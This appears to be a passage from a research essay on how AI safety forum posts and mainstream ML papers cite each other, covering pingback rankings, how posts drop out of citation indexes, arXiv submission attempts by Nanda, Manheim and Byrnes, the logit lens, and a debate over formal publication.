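The genealogy's count of interpretability papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The compiler had removed the bare word "interpretability" from the search because it matched so much of general machine learning.

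The interpretability count rose 9.5-fold from 2021 to 2025, slightly less than the genealogy's broader count of safety papers, which rose 11-fold. Interpretability grew faster only in the final year, by 2.6-fold compared with 1.7-fold. As with RLHF, part of the rise reflects changing vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe NLP researchers adopting the word "mechanistic" as students and funders became interested in it.

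### Signs of convergence

Saphra and Wiegreffe already saw the two communities moving closer in 2024. Established NLP researchers were speaking at mechanistic workshops, and mechanistic researchers were submitting more work to the large machine learning conferences. Mechanistic researchers still tended to avoid the NLP venues where others had similar aims, although Belinkov had publicly invited them to submit.

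Later author lists mix the groups more thoroughly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety non-profits Apollo Research and METR, along with academics from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. Mor Geva, one of its authors, also co-wrote the NLP citation study and the 2026 position paper by Orgad and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe also co-wrote the position paper, and Coefficient Giving supported three of its authors, including Saphra.

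The position paper also cites a mix of sources, including NLP studies of probing and model editing, Anthropic's research, and arguments that Nate Soares of MIRI posted under his forum name, So8res. In this case, at least, researchers with roots in NLP have read the safety community's less formal writing and responded to it.

A few prominent collaborations can't show that the average paper has changed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe the clash led to a productive dialogue, but they offer no citation data and think academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". A better test would be to count how many mechanistic papers from each year since 2021 cite earlier NLP work on the same method. The papers on activation patching would be a good start, since the two 2020 papers are easy to search for.

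Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to improve both the safety and the performance of models. They acknowledge that some safety researchers consider safety the only proper goal and see performance gains as a potential hazard. Those researchers might regard Mamba's use of induction heads as a reason to publish less, even though it would be a success if measured by citations.

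## How forum posts and conference papers cite, and how posts become citable

Most forum posts, unlike Anthropic's web articles, have no reference list. An author on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum usually credits earlier work by hyperlinking a few words of a sentence to a paper, another post, a single comment or a tweet. Conference papers end with a list that gives the author names, title and year of every cited work.

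A link is more convenient for readers than a reference because they can open the source at once and can usually tell from the sentence why it is cited. A reference lasts longer because it identifies the work instead of its location. It still makes sense after a website moves, and a citation index can match it to a record.

### Comments, reviews and pingbacks

The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The people planning a peer-reviewed alignment journal write in *An alignment journal features and policies* that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often gets no thorough expert review. They are promoting an alternative, which may bias their assessment. They also plan to pay reviewers,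 which suggests that expert attention is scarce at journals too.

Reviewers tell authors which papers they have missed, which bears directly on the complaint about reinvented methods. *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) gathered 76,143 reviews of 21,598 submissions to machine learning conferences. About 12% of the reviews recommended papers to cite, and reviewers found missing citations in about 35% of the submissions.

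Forum authors who never submit to a conference don't get this check. But the figures also show that authors at mainstream conferences often overlook relevant work, so a list of omissions in safety papers would mean little without a similar list from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted how often forum commenters point out earlier research.

LessWrong counts links between its own pages, which it calls pingbacks. One 2022 post about moving forum research to arXiv has 11 pingbacks. Seven come from other posts, including the same weekly summary on two forums, and four come from comments. Pingbacks are looser than citations because a passing remark in a comment can produce one.

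*2022 and all time posts by pingback count* ranks posts by these links, partly to find neglected work for the site's annual review. The main ranking adds up the karma, or net votes, of the pages that link to a post, so a link from a popular page counts for more. These are the five 2022 posts with the most pingbacks, and two others that come up again below:

| Post | Author | Pingbacks | From other authors | Total karma of linking pages |
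|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 159 | 157 | 12,518 |
| "Simulators" | janus | 128 | 123 | 7,723 |
| "A central AI alignment problem" | Nate Soares | 97 | 90 | 7,728 |
| "Without specific countermeasures..." | Ajeya Cotra | 84 | 84 | 5,147 |
| "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 74 | 73 | 8,158 |
| "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | Neel Nanda | 49 | 42 | 3,474 |
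| "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", part 3 | Steven Byrnes | 37 | 9 | 3,059 |

The 99 posts with the most pingbacks have 2,479 between them, and 503 of these (20%) come from the post's own author. Two authors who wrote long series and linked the parts together account for more than half of the 503. Byrnes's 12 posts on brain-like AI account for 191 of them, and three posts by David Gross on virtues such as resolve and caution account for 69. Without those 15 posts, the share falls to 11%, close to the 10% of references in the natural sciences that go to papers sharing an author. The comparison is loose, because the 11% is a share of the links that popular posts receive, while the 10% is a share of the references that papers make.

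A LessWrong post's pingback count includes only links from other posts on the forum, so it leaves out citations from papers and the post's own links to mainstream papers. The pingback ranking is good evidence of what forum authors read and respond to on the forum, but it can't be used to calculate an in-citation or out-citation rate, because both depend on links between forum posts and papers.

### How a link drops out of an index

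Suppose a conference paper draws on a forum post. Several things have to happen before a citation study counts the connection:

1. The author puts the post in the reference list. If the author gives only a web address in a footnote, software that reads the list will miss it.
2. The index extracts the list from the paper and splits it into entries.
3. The index finds a record that matches the entry. If it has no record of the post, it must create one or leave the entry unattached.
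4. The study includes the post in its corpus. A study of conference papers will not.

*Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* illustrates the third step. Where a reviewer had given a web link, the researchers downloaded the file and discarded it if it wasn't a scientific paper. They matched other references by title, using DBLP and Semantic Scholar. This was sensible for a study of papers, but it meant that a reviewer's advice to cite a LessWrong post would not have appeared in the data.

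Links from a post are usually lost sooner, because most indexes never process the post. Google Scholar is a partial exception, since it crawls the web. According to *Google Scholar*, a guide for managers of a research repository, the search engine needs machine-readable details about each item. For an article, it also requires a PDF with the title in large type, the authors on the line below, and a section headed "References" or "Bibliography". An ordinary forum post has none of these. In 2022, a LessWrong member announced a weekly series collecting arXiv papers that seemed important for alignment. Even if each instalment linked to dozens of mainstream papers, a standard citation count would probably include none of those links.

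Blog posts can be included in citation tracking. Front Matter's *Tracking references of Rogue Scholar blog posts* explains that Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, collects the links from any "References" section in a post. If a link is a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals use, the archive looks up the details of the cited work. Rogue Scholar also gives every post its own DOI and collects citations to it weekly from Crossref. But this system would miss most links in a typical LessWrong post, because they are scattered through the text instead of listed in a "References" section.

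The invented corpus can show whether the losses raise or lower each measure. Suppose its 2,000 safety papers also make 2,000 references to forum posts, and the 48,000 mainstream papers make 500. There are 1,000 posts, all about AI safety, and each has ten links. Of the 10,000 links, 6,000 go to other posts, 3,000 to safety papers and 1,000 to mainstream papers. The second column below shows what an index without posts would report. The third adds the papers' references to posts, and the last also adds the posts' own links.

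| Measure | Without posts | With papers' references to posts | With posts' own links too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of the corpus | 4% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Out-citation rate | 70% | 66% | 52% |
| In-citation rate | 62% | 58% | 43% |
| Safety citing safety, observed-to-expected | 7.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Mainstream citing safety, observed-to-expected | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 25 | 43 |

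On these numbers, leaving out forum posts makes AI safety look more open than it is. It inflates the out-citation rate because most of the missing links stay within the field, and the in-citation rate because few of the missing citations to safety work come from mainstream authors.

Adding forum posts would have raised the out-citation rate if more than 66% of their links went to mainstream work, and lowered it if less than 66% did. Posts that report experiments or review new papers may well exceed that share, but arguments about AI risk probably don't.

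The ratio for safety papers citing their own field falls before it rises. It falls because 1,000 extra posts raise the expected share from 4% to 5.9%, while safety papers cite those posts only 2,000 times. The ratio depends heavily on how many posts count as part of the literature. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who is active on LessWrong, put the site's total at roughly 100,000 posts. Adding them all as safety documents would raise the expected share to 68%, and safety papers would then appear to cite their own field at half the rate expected by chance, which is absurd. Most of the 100,000 posts are not research, and many are not about AI. A study would need to choose a narrower set in advance, such as posts on the Alignment Forum. The odds ratio avoids part of the problem because it doesn't use the number of documents.

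Researchers could recover much of the missing data without waiting for the indexes to change. They could search the full text of papers for the forums' web addresses, which would also find posts that authors mention only in footnotes. Links from posts are even easier to collect, since a web page marks every link in its code. Deciding which links count as citations would be harder, because forum authors also link to definitions, jokes and their own earlier comments.

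### Tools for citing a post

LessWrong's members have discussed how to make posts citable for years. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, part of the preparation for a review of the site's 2018 posts, they considered how to make LessWrong an acceptable source for Wikipedia and Google Scholar. One participant found that Google Scholar had already indexed the Alignment Forum version of one of their posts. Google Scholar listed no citations to the post, so the participant guessed that it had been indexed because of its formatting.

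Gwern thought Google Scholar would be the easier target, because it is automated and can't be as selective as Wikipedia's editors. He had just added hidden meta tags, such as `citation_title`, `citation_author` and `citation_publication_date`, to his own site's pages so that crawlers could identify each page's title, author and date. He had copied the tags from the physicist Michael Nielsen's websites and wasn't sure which were necessary. In a January 2023 LessWrong discussion, he reported that the tags had worked, though he still had to merge duplicate records by hand.

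The 2023 discussion began with a complaint that neither LessWrong nor the Alignment Forum offered an easy way to cite a post in an academic paper. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, provides an entry in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to manage references. Nanda replied that a BibTeX button would be simple to build but only mildly useful unless Google Scholar and similar services also tracked citations to posts, which would be harder to achieve.

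The lack of a button that generates BibTeX entries probably deters few authors who have already decided to cite a post, because anyone can write an entry by hand in a minute or two. A LessWrong user who later requested the feature claimed that the inconvenience explains much of why policy reports ignore research on the forums, but this was a guess about how research analysts work. Someone with authority over the site's code welcomed the idea and offered to accept the feature if somebody wrote it, so LessWrong still lacked the button at that point. They also noted that many authors use pseudonyms, so an automatic entry would credit a username.

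The EA Forum has had similar trouble. When its members checked, Google Scholar listed only about 48 of its pages, some under the wrong titles. A developer had prepared code to add the tags but worried that Google might treat so much non-academic material as spam. A search engine specialist was more than 90% confident that Google would just ignore unwanted pages.

Even a proper listing does not guarantee citations. Another participant in the earlier discussion recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy index whose entries go to Google Scholar automatically, but said that in their experience it made work more visible without bringing citations. Better metadata would mainly help record the citations that posts already receive.

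### Posts that tried to cross over

The alternative is to turn the post into a paper. In August 2022 a LessWrong post argued that many contributions on the two forums could easily be on arXiv, where searches would find them and they could accumulate citations. The author accepted that most posts did not belong there, but thought some might take less than an hour of work to put there. One mathematician who replied had put 28 papers on arXiv, usually in under 15 minutes each, but others had found it much harder.

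The clearest success was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which appeared on arXiv in March 2018. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had sorted the ways this happens into types in a forum post, and David Manheim, who had written about the law elsewhere, pushed to turn the post into a paper. Manheim estimated that the extra arguments, diagrams, typesetting and editing took them and their helpers about a hundred hours in total.

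By August 2022, about four and a half years after the paper appeared on arXiv, Manheim counted 7 citations in the first year and about 50 since. The later rate was roughly 15 a year, twice the initial rate. Nobody knows how many citations the post would have received by itself, so these figures don't measure how much converting it to a paper added. But other authors did use an idea from the forum in work indexed by Google Scholar.

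Manheim had also helped bring two newer forum projects to arXiv, and Google had not yet recorded citations to either. One was a paper with Issa Rice on why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents reason and act. Manheim first guessed that turning Rice's post into a paper had taken about 100 hours. Rice had logged 89, and Manheim then remembered another 20 to 60 of his own, which brought the total nearer 150. Rice had spent perhaps 20 hours writing the original post, although most of the thinking had happened earlier, during another project.

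Converting the post took several times as long as writing it. Manheim thought much of that time was well spent, because the new text, figures and references improved the work. He was less happy to spend time adjusting margins and adopting a scholarly style, which added nothing of substance.

The other project was a report on a large effort to model the risks from transformative AI. The team had put in at least 1,000 hours and probably closer to 3,000. Turning its posts into a paper took only a few dozen more hours of editing and cost about $2,000, which was little for a project that large. The team didn't use LaTeX, the typesetting system that arXiv prefers, and its diagrams were screenshots.

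Manheim also gave a less flattering example, a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" that he had put on arXiv without realising that work by Paul Christiano and others had already overtaken it. The paper had never been on the forum, where somebody might have told him, and preprint servers don't check for missing references.

Nanda's case shows how unpredictable arXiv could be. He and Tom Lieberum had studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Their post explained the algorithm that a small network had learned for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It was the seventh most-linked LessWrong post of 2022.

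Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a type of content the site does not accept. Dan Hendrycks replied that one of the moderators seemed to think well of the analysis, and he blamed the formatting. Nanda paid someone about $200 to typeset the post in LaTeX and tried again. arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being.

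Nanda, Lieberum and three others, including Jacob Steinhardt, soon developed the research into *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which appeared at ICLR, a mainstream venue, in 2023. An index can easily record citations to that paper, but the post's 49 pingbacks are in a separate system, so anyone measuring the work's influence would have to combine the two.

Steven Byrnes wrote a series of posts on brain-like AI that connects neuroscience with AI safety. He hired someone to write scripts that turned the posts into a single PDF, but arXiv rejected it without explanation. He then put it on OSF, a free service where researchers share papers and data. Byrnes suspected that arXiv objected to the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects with little mathematics, but he did not claim to know.

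The cases give little support to the belief, held by some people in the discussion, that arXiv was hostile to AI safety or to independent researchers. Manheim had posted papers there without an academic affiliation and never had trouble, and Hendrycks had posted a good deal of safety work. Hendrycks's rule of thumb was that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The agent foundations paper would have failed that test if the earlier modelling project isn't counted, yet arXiv accepted it. Looking like a paper seems to have mattered more than the subject or the hours spent, though it wasn't enough to get Nanda's second attempt accepted.

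**The logit lens.** A post can also become a standard reference without turning into a paper at all. In August 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong author, nostalgebraist, described a way to see what a language model is "thinking" partway through its computation. A transformer passes a list of numbers through its layers and converts the final list into a score for every word or word fragment it knows. The logit lens applies the same conversion early:

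scores at layer ℓ = W × norm(h)

Here h is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, norm rescales it as the model would at the end, and W is the model's own conversion table. If the fifth of twelve layers already gives "Paris" the highest score after "The capital of France is", the model has computed the answer well before the last layer.

Researchers elsewhere adopted the logit lens and credited the post. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, cites it and corrects some of the errors that arise when earlier layers represent information differently from the last. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Chris Wendler and colleagues, cites it and uses the logit lens to study whether a multilingual model uses English internally when it works in other languages. That paper appeared at ACL, one of the conferences whose researchers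 complained that mechanistic work ignored them.

Academics do cite the forum post that introduced the logit lens. This case is probably unusual, since the method is easy to run, has a memorable name and answers a question that many people had. As with Anthropic's web articles, a citation index may have no record of the post to attach the citations to. Some authors will also cite only the tuned lens paper, or name the method without a citation.

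### What arXiv accepts now

Making forum posts citable by putting them on arXiv has become harder since 2022, especially for conceptual work. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* says that arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. Several of the most-linked posts of 2022 are arguments or research proposals, so the most important posts on the forum are often the least suitable for arXiv, whatever their quality.

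At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to The Decoder, neither had ever been an official content type, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating an institutional email address as enough for a first submission, so new authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

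arXiv made these changes to cope with a flood of low-quality submissions, many of them written by AI. They were not aimed at safety research, but they affect it unevenly. A forum author with a new experiment can still submit it once somebody endorses them. An author with a long argument about why a training method is dangerous may now have to get it through peer review first.

The planned journal could help with some of this. Its organisers intend to give articles DOIs, publish them mainly as web pages with PDFs available, and pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*. Each accepted paper would come with a reviewer's summary covering its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work. The organisers tried a cheaper version at the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, where reviewing cost about $850 per paper. They found that the first reports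 arrived promptly but later replies were slower.

### Whether formal publication is worth it

David Krueger's 2023 post urging safety researchers to publish in academic venues started the fullest debate on the subject. Krueger listed the excuses he had heard for not publishing and offered the cynical explanation that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their work. Outsiders must come to them to learn about it, and no one with more experience criticises it or makes it obsolete. He half-seriously proposed that funders require outputs that outsiders can follow.

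Several people disputed that staying on the forum gives authors a moat. Anybody can read the Alignment Forum for free, and many find web pages easier to read than PDFs. One commenter thought people's stated reasons were the real ones, namely that formatting their work for academics is tedious and not worth the time. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives. A weaker version of his point still holds, since staying on a forum does protect authors from some competition and criticism, whether or not they want it to.

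Byrnes gave the most developed defence of posts. He argued that a researcher who can write a machine learning paper can also write a post without safety jargon, and he thought such a post would have a comparable chance of reaching machine learning researchers for far less effort. He estimated that, for some projects, preparing conference papers would cut the amount of other research done by half or more. He agreed that communicating with outsiders is worthwhile and objected only to shifting more effort towards it, arguing that academics who worry about AI risk already do a lot of it and that good ideas would spread through them.

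Byrnes argued from his own experience. After two years of full-time work on alignment, about half of it on neuroscience, he had written no peer-reviewed papers on the subject, but he was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had put the same effort into publishing. He contacted researchers and read their work closely. Authors sometimes told him that he might be the first person other than close collaborators and referees to have read their paper in detail.

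This is plausible, and citations would miss this kind of influence, since a neuroscientist who changed an experiment after talking to Byrnes would probably not cite a blog series. But this is his own impression of his reach, which depended on how much effort he put into contacting people. A commenter replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, whereas early-career researchers without one would find it hard to be taken seriously without a record that academics recognise. The 12 posts from his series in the pingback ranking have only 56 links from other authors, but neuroscientists mostly don't post on LessWrong, so we can learn little from these links about his readers in that field.

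On the other side, a former consultant who prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies said the summaries almost always excluded anything missing from Google Scholar and the main repositories. Another forum member had shown LessWrong articles to machine learning researchers. Some were wary because the author was little known, a concern that plainer language would not overcome. Others said that without more code or mathematics they could not tell whether the claims were wrong.

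Manheim argued that authors weigh the wrong drawbacks. Most of the benefit of a clear, checked paper goes to other people, so individual researchers will write fewer of them than would be good for the field. He also warned that researchers can easily feel they are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly dismiss as incomplete or already known. This risk is a better argument for review than the hope of citations. It also matches the NLP researchers' complaint about rediscovered methods. Reviewers found missing references in 35% of conference submissions, which suggests that review does catch some rediscoveries.

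The argument is strongest for empirical work that resembles existing machine learning research, such as the grokking analysis. It is weaker for work that doesn't clearly belong to an academic field, where reviewers may not know the relevant literature either. One forum participant estimated that posts that only link to a long PDF lose about 80% of their audience on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Authors who want to reach both academics and forum readers usually need to write a paper and a readable post.

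The two sides were closer on preprints. Byrnes thought posting to arXiv without peer review was sometimes a great choice, because it gives the work most of the standing of a paper in much less time. Manheim recommended starting with arXiv. The 2025 rule removes that compromise for many conceptual papers, which now need peer review before arXiv will consider them.

About two years after Krueger's post, one participant wrote that the community had moved significantly towards academic publication. If so, citation trends will be harder to interpret. When safety authors publish papers instead of posts, their links to one another become indexed citations. The field's measured out-citation rate could then fall, making the field look more insular even if its authors' reading hadn't changed.
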